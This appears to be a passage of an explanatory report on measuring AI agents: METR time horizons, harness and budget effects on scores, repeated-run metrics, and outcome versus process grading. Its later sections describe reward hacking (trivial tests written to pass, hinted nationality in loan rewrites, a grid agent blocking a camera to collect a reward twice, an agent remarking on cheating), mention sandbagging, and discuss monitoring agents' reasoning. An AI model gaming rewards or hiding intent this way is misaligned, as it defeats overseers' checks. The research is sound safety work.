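### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

To reliably estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it mostly can't. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks that drove the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less.

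METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in version 1.1 (January 2026). It increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Most of the shorter tasks have measured times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic analysis that uses METR's data, found 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench with lengths based on human attempts, out of roughly 160 in the suite.

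When an agent passes nearly every task in a suite, its horizon is an extrapolation. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. Its 50% horizon is about 20 hours if the slope β is 0.5, but about 12 hours if β is 0.7, and both slopes might fit the same few failures equally well.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is much less certain than its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In January, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, a difference of 3.7 doublings. At the rate METR had measured since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the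 measurement "extremely noisy."

In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the task suite could measure. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, and the day it added the result, it posted a notice that the current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please, describes the excitement that followed online. A figure of at least 16 hours could mean a small improvement on Opus 4.6 or a very large one.

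Adding tasks changes what the horizon measures. GPT-5, released 29 months after the first GPT-4, had a horizon 26 times as long on the original suite (138 minutes against 5.4) and 61 times as long on version 1.1 (214 minutes against 3.5). Switching to the new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule. All these figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

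### The 50% bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the excitement about Mythos rested on too low a standard. He says the main weakness of generative AI is its unreliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address at all. He adds that METR had not really run out of tasks, since its suite would leave plenty of room for improvement if the required success rate were 80% or 95%.

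Earlier models had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If Mythos resembled them, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would go with an 80% horizon of roughly three to four hours. That is well within the range that METR's tasks cover, so for the strongest models the 80% figure should be steadier than the 50% figure.

METR replies to the first point that the choice of success rate makes little difference to the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Broken tasks would also distort it badly. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct solutions, no agent can reach 99% on tasks of any length.

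The people in the study also failed in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. Some presumably gave up on tasks they could have finished, so the failure rate isn't a fair measure of human reliability. But it does mean that a task's length isn't the time in which a professional could be counted on to finish it.

Marcus is right that a 50% horizon shouldn't reassure anyone who needs dependable work. An employer who can't check the results would want to know the 99% horizon, and the two curves discussed earlier give values for it that differ by a factor of eight.

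### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept the general form of the formula but replaced the logarithm of human time with a curve, shared by all the models, that could rise faster in some places than in others.

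The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

A more flexible curve will always fit old data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks not used in the fitting. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their models to four, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They compared the predictions with those of a strong alternative, a version of METR's formula in which all AI models share one value of β. Alexander Barry had tried that version in a research note for METR in March 2026 and found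 that it predicted better than the published method. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models scored better than that version on all twelve measures.

The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the different methods give nearly the same results, so the flat stretch barely changes the recent horizons. It does make the older part of the chart harder to interpret, because a rise from 4 to 15 minutes may have reflected only a small gain in ability.

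Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score based on its results across all the tasks, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record ability on this suite well even where its horizon lengths in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which comes from the models' results and not from any assumption about release dates.

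Their analysis also found that a model's attempts at the same task all agreed 83% of the time. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, they would all have agreed only about 60% of the time. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the same number of independent runs would, so METR mostly needs more tasks to narrow the intervals.

### The update of November 2026

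On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models' ability to speed up AI research. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that require research judgement.

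Adding longer tasks addresses the shortage of long tasks that made the figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos so uncertain. But timing people on them is expensive, and METR was already estimating most task lengths above eight hours instead of measuring them. Errors in these estimates won't affect the doubling time if they are by the same factor at every length, but they will if people misjudge a month's work by a larger factor than a day's.

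Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, raised another problem. The tasks in version 1.1 go up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Suppose 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for agents than 30-hour tasks. A small gain in ability would then more than triple an agent's horizon, from 30 hours to 100. If difficulty instead rose sharply with length, the horizon would barely move even as agents improved a great deal. They recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see how quickly difficulty rises over the range a new model has just gained.

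## How much do budget, tools and repeated runs change a score?

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks depending on the harness, the spending limit and the rule for counting attempts. These often change the score by more than the difference between two competing models.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

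The difference comes from what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). This mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none". The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

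OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and it also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same interface. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this comparison too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But a common harness doesn't handicap every model equally, since a model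 trained to build on its earlier reasoning presumably loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning. For someone who will use Astra through OpenAI's own software, 99.9% is the more relevant figure.

The choice of a shared harness can decide whether two models look equal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested two coding models on SWE-bench Verified. In R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview was trained in, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Devstral-2 scored 34.9%. In a simpler harness that the team wrote, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and Devstral-2 scored 63.5%.

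Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and it often involves adding tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Adding tools doesn't always help, and neither does using the developer's own harness. On RepoMod-Bench, GPT-5.2 did worse in OpenAI's harness than in an open-source one. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the elicitation was poor, or that the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging).

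### What a spending limit leaves out

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Agents must prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models settled none.

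Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the limit would have excluded them all. But Astra also made 172 further attempts at 56 other conjectures, which make up most of the set, and all of them failed.

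The 3% score also depends on the prices used to calculate spending. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness charged the agent at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about half the real ones. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the true cost was $405, which was over the limit. Counting it would have raised the score to 4.4%. Their correction can't show how Astra would have behaved with an accurate budget display, which showed only about $160 when it had really spent $300. In a July survey of ways to measure ability, METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget and the scoring rule, because someone with a week to work will plan differently from someone with a day.

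A limit on how many tokens (fragments of text) an agent can read and write cuts off long tasks first. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for cybersecurity and software tasks rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend in time horizons about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A published doubling time therefore depends on the evaluator's token limit as well as on the models.

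Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from extra guesses, since agents in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Extra guesses are useful to a customer only if there is a way to tell which answer is right.

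A low token limit can still make sense for comparing strong models. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. But the resulting score describes performance at that budget. If performance was still rising when the model reached the limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### The expenditure horizon

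Evaluators can also compare whole curves of performance against spending. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a skilled person achieve the same improvement. This measure is meant for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster.

The evaluator first converts all costs into dollars, including people's hours, computing time for experiments, and charges for using the model. The evaluator then plots improvement against money spent, with one curve for people and one for the agent. In METR's experience, agents make quick gains on a small budget and then slow down, while people keep making progress. The agent achieves more for the money up to the budget where the curves cross, and people achieve more beyond it. If an agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross and the measure no longer works.

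METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR how long they had spent on six improvements, which came to about 14 hours for each 1% gain in speed. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every contribution, scaled those estimates up to match what the contributors had said, and settled on 16 hours per 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

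Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. Opus 4.8's horizon means that it matched human contributors up to a gain of about 1.3%.

Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will partly be selecting lucky runs. METR repeated every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The human side of the comparison is much less certain. METR recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about what a 1% gain costs people:

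| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Going from the first assumption to the second multiplies the assumed human cost by 2.5 and Opus 4.8's horizon by 27. Over this range the agent's gains per dollar are close to a person's, so a small change in the slope of the human line moves the crossing point a long way. The order of the two models also changes, and $14,400 is more than the run's budget, so that figure seems to be an extrapolation. METR thinks $2,500 is probably too low because it leaves out the research that contributors drew on. The dollar figures are therefore very rough. The finding that newer models made real progress where GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made none is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the price of labour.

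The agents made real progress, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun, and concludes that agents working alone had contributed little by comparison. The Decoder pointed out that the test did not include Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also did not measure people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use these models.

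### At least once, or every time

When an agent attempts a task several times, the evaluator has to decide what counts as success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With a 70% success rate and eight runs, pass@8 is over 99.9% and pass^8 is about 6%.

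Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts matter little and a reliable check can pick out a good one, as Lean does with proofs. It also suits assessing what a hacker could do with an agent, if the hacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Pass^k suits repeated work that nobody checks, such as processing refunds, where every failure affects a customer. For a single unchecked attempt, the ordinary success rate (pass@1) is the right measure.

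The average success rate across a benchmark doesn't determine either measure. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the others scores 70% on both pass@8 and pass^8. A gap between the two shows that results vary from run to run on the same task. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, pass^3 scores were a third to a half of pass@3 scores.

Counting only the tasks a model solves on every run can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% all 20 times (its pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. If Astra's chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, its pass^20 would have been practically zero, so it must have been almost perfectly reliable on nearly half of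 them.

The pass^k score also depends on how it is estimated. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those runs, 35 contain only successes, which gives a pass^3 of 29%. Bjarnason and colleagues use this method. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 34%. The business benchmark uses this second method and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

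### More runs or more tasks

One run per task is often too few to compare similar agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their setups ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a new agent beats an old one by two points on a single run, the difference may be due to chance. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero did not remove the variation.

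Repeating the runs removes only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between runs from the differences between tasks. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and *v* is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs shrink only the second term. Take an agent that succeeds half the time on average, with τ² = 0.1 and *v* = 0.15:

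| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

A score from 200 different tasks, each run once, predicts performance on other tasks of the same kind nearly as precisely as a score from 1,000 runs spread over 100 tasks. If only the average on the tested tasks matters, enough repeated runs can make it as precise as needed.

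GPT-5.2's average success rate on the business tasks was 46.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.1% to 49.4%. The benchmark's developers calculated the interval by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 runs of each task together. The 10,140 runs gave about as precise an estimate as 950 independent runs would have, and treating them all as independent would have made the interval less than a third as wide.

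The tasks may also be related, which the formula above doesn't account for. Three of the 68 Erdős conjectures propose different answers to the same problem, so proving one would disprove the other two. One discovery could therefore add 4.4 points to a model's score, more than Astra scored in the whole benchmark run. Another seven conjectures concern Sidon sets, and Adamczewski and Bloom say one new insight might settle them all, though that would surprise them. An evaluator can resample groups of related tasks instead of single tasks, but has to decide which tasks belong together.

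### What a report has to state

By late October 2026, according to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI mathematics usually leave out the failures, so that the solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". For others to compare a score, its report should give:

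- the exact model and its reasoning effort;
- the harness, including the tools and what the model can remember;
- the limit on tokens, money and time, the prices used, and whether the agent knew the limit;
- the number of runs per task, the rule for counting successes, and how anyone chose between attempts;
- the number of tasks, which of them are related, and what the error bars represent;
- any runs that the evaluator discarded or repeated.

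Error bars need explaining because conventions differ. Epoch AI's show one standard error on either side, while a 95% interval is about twice as wide. For Astra's two successes in 68 attempts, a 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 10%. A model that solved none could have a true success rate of up to 5%, so the benchmark scores alone don't establish that Astra is better than the other four models. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence of what Astra can do, since it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. But the other models had only one attempt at each problem, and Epoch AI varied the budget and setup across Astra's attempts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

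## Should the grader look at the result or at the steps?

Most of the scores discussed so far come from outcome grading. Researchers use the term process grading for three different practices:

- rewarding a model for each step during training, so that it learns which steps to take;
- giving credit in a test for milestones, such as finding the right account codes before filing an expense claim;
- reading the trajectory for conduct that the result does not show, such as a broken rule or a lucky guess.

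Milestone credit is often just outcome grading in smaller pieces, because it is based on files and records that exist when the run ends. The other two practices require someone to judge the steps. One can fail while the other works, since a reader who reliably spots broken rules may still be unable to say which of two permitted steps was better.

### The first comparisons, in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. A program can check the answer, but the written steps may be wrong even when the answer is right. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculated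 six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12.

The team trained one version of a language model by rewarding correct final answers and another by having it imitate full solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the team picked one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict whether a solution is right. A reward model can learn from final answers (an outcome reward model) or from people's verdicts on individual steps (a process reward model). Annotators checked 1,560 solutions to train the process reward model.

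| Training | How the team picked a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of full solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of full solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

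The two kinds of training led to nearly the same share of wrong answers, and rewarding final answers needed far less human input, a few tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But models trained only on final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty steps. The figures for faulty steps are noisy because raters disagreed. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

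The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, but its verdicts agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with the human labels for steps 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same effect deliberately. It rewards a model only for predicting whether a solution is right, and the model also gets better at checking steps. The argument again depends on the outcome being determined by whether the steps are valid.

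Six months after the DeepMind study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder set. They mostly chose solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied these probabilities, and picked the solution with the highest product. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

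Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to how precisely step labels locate errors. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks another solution wrong, and more from one that also shows the first six steps were sound and the seventh was not. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical ones, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data.

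The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind team compared roughly a small number of step labels with a large number of outcome labels, and the OpenAI team's curves show about equal performance for those amounts. The studies also measured different things. The OpenAI team trained only the reward model that chose between solutions, not the model that produced them. The DeepMind team also trained the solver on rewards from both kinds of reward model, and the solver got 12.9% of answers wrong with step rewards and 12.7% with outcome rewards. Step labels can therefore help a great deal in choosing between solutions without giving a better reward for training.

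The DeepMind annotators saw a full reference solution, and the OpenAI labellers saw the correct final answer, so neither experiment shows how well people judge steps when they know less than the system they are grading.

### Rewarding an agent's steps

A line of algebra is usually right or wrong, but an agent's action is harder to label. Opening an irrelevant file wastes a few seconds, and deleting a failing test may be sensible or disastrous depending on what the agent does next. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, researchers therefore estimate an action's value from the outcomes that follow it. They could, for instance, restart a run many times from just before the action and from just after it. If 40% of the runs restarted before the action succeed and 60% of those restarted after it do, the action probably helped. With this method, people don't have to label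 the steps themselves, but each label is a forecast of the outcome, so it has the same faults as the grader that judged the outcomes.

Learned step graders have their own weaknesses. A model trained to maximise a process reward model's score can exploit the reward model's quirks without reasoning any better, according to *VeriGate* (2026). *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models often fail on mathematics harder than the problems they were trained on, and do worse than ordinary models prompted to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned grader with program checks, such as whether a step returned the expected type of data. An agent can't pass such a check by writing something persuasive, but data of the right type can still be wrong.

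Graders can also give more feedback, with less effort, by awarding partial credit for the outcome. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained an open model at the data company Surge AI on 363 office tasks, each typically needing 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program checked the final state of the files against a list of criteria. The simplest reward would have been all-or-nothing. Researchers call this a sparse reward because most runs earn nothing. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all eight score zero. In a trial with four attempts per task, the model fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks at least once.

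The team therefore gave partial credit for the share of criteria met, which researchers call a dense reward. It also guaranteed runs scoring below 0.5 a minimum reward for effort of up to 0.40, based on whether they made tool calls, used several different tools and finished normally. Under this scheme, 82.7% of the tasks in the trial produced some reward. That figure includes rewards for effort alone, so it overstates how often the model made progress. The minimum also hides differences in progress, because a run that earns the full minimum gets 0.40 whether it meets one criterion in ten or four.

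Mehta and colleagues gave one reward for the whole run. They had first tried rewarding partial runs, but the model learned to earn rewards for the beginning of a task without finishing it. With the whole-run reward, the share of tasks fully completed rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out tasks and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Pro, although none of the training tasks involved software engineering. On the coding tasks, the share of runs in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although no part of the reward was for running tests.

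This is some evidence that rewarding results can improve an agent's working habits. But the team had first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and the habit of testing may have come from those runs. The team trained only one model and did not separate the effects of imitation from those of rewarding results.

### Grading against an expert's procedure

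For work without a single right answer, a grader can compare the agent's steps with how an expert would do the job. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had experts write a procedure for each kind of task, then used it both to instruct the agents and to grade them. In one set of 33 tasks, agents turn a design file into a working web interface. Under the procedure, written by four front-end engineers, the agent should first inspect the design, then record its colours and spacing in a file, build the components, and preview the result before publishing it. The grading criteria refer to events visible in the trajectory, such as creating the colour-and-spacing file before any component.

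Three AI models scored how well each run followed the procedure, and another compared screenshots of the result with the original design. Gupta and Chandwani report that the three judges agreed with each other more when they used the experts' criteria than when they used criteria written by an AI model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.60 over the same 92 runs. The number of criteria also fell from eight to four, which may explain some of the increase.

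Agreement between the AI judges doesn't show that their scores are right. A human expert also rated the finished interfaces, and on single runs the expert's ratings agreed with the judges' barely better than chance, at 0.08 for the result scores and 0.06 for the process scores. The low process figure is less surprising, since the expert looked only at the product. When ratings were averaged over many runs, both the judges and the expert rated Google's agent below Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

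The previewing step gives evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agent previewed its work in only 5 of 34 runs, partly because its harness had no automatic preview check, while Google's did so in all 30. Yet the expert preferred the OpenAI agent's pages in 57% of comparisons and the Google agent's in 31%, so an agent that skips a recommended step can evidently still produce better work. But the expert compared only published pages. OpenAI's agent published a page in only 21 of its 34 runs, while Google's always did, a weakness that the process score picked up and the side-by-side comparison missed.

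In a small trial with seven pairs of runs, agents given the procedure got process scores 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale. This is unsurprising, because the judges were checking for the steps the procedure lists. Only two of the seven runs without the procedure produced a publishable page, which is more informative.

### When the grader doesn't understand the step

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. They use chip design to illustrate the advantages of outcome feedback. A program can measure a layout's area and power use, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. Grading only the result also lets the agent use methods its grader would not have thought of.

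A grader who is less able than the agent may reject a good step because it looks wrong to them. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A grader who shared their view would have marked the move down, but could still have seen who won the game.

A step grader's small errors also compound over a long run. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of good steps and one rejection fails the run, a flawless run of 40 steps passes only 67% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, as the OpenAI reward model does, has a similar effect. Ten sound steps rated at 99% each score 0.90 and forty score 0.67, so a longer solution scores lower even if it contains no mistakes. Averaging the steps avoids this, but then a single fatal error hardly lowers the score.

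Grading the outcome avoids this problem with length, but the grader can miss how the agent got the result, as happened with the wrapped programs in the RepoMod trial. An agent might also read a colleague's private email and then file a perfect expense claim. A lucky guess doesn't harm the current task, but anyone who mistakes it for skill will expect the agent to succeed again.

A grader can notice that a step breaks a rule even if they can't judge how good the step is. Someone who could not have written the software can still see that the agent opened a forbidden folder. This suggests that graders could score the result and override the score if the agent broke a rule, instead of rating every step. This works only if someone has written the rule down and the violation is visible in the record.

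### Approval in place of later results

During training, an agent can also use early steps to make later ones easier to score well on. *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that writes tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the whole problem.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, credits each step with the rewards that follow it. Trivial tests therefore lead to a total of 1.9 and thorough ones to 1.5, and the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits a step only with its own reward:

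ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the first step, and A₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The code's score no longer affects how the agent learns to write tests. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

In the experiment, ordinary training produced simple tests, high measured rewards and code that did badly on hidden tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards and better code. Both methods used the same rewards for both steps, so rewarding steps did not by itself prevent the cheating. MONA prevented it by keeping the later reward from influencing how the first step was trained.

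A second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities, then used that tone to make its decision. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent can without that information. In a third test, an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, and MONA prevented this.

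The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the step. When the team based approval of the rewritten application on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent went back to hinting at nationality. This rules out the easy method of labelling an agent's actions by their outcomes. A person or a model has to judge whether the step looks sensible before the outcome is known.

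That requirement also limits MONA's performance. An agent trained this way won't learn a plan whose value its overseer can't foresee, so it would find a move like AlphaGo's difficult or impossible to reach. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems because they think the risk from incomprehensible plans is still small enough that better monitoring is preferable. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that stores the expected test answers. Developers would have to make each step small enough to judge, which could mean a very large number of judgements for an agent that works for days. The tests with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how well approval would work over such a long run.

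### Who should read the agent's reasoning?

Some of the best evidence in a trajectory is what the agent writes to itself before it acts. In the RepoMod trial, the agent wrote a remark about cheating, so the reader didn't have to infer its intention from the code. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if it writes out such an intention. But the written reasoning may not match the computation inside the model, so the absence of any mention of cheating is much weaker evidence than an admission.

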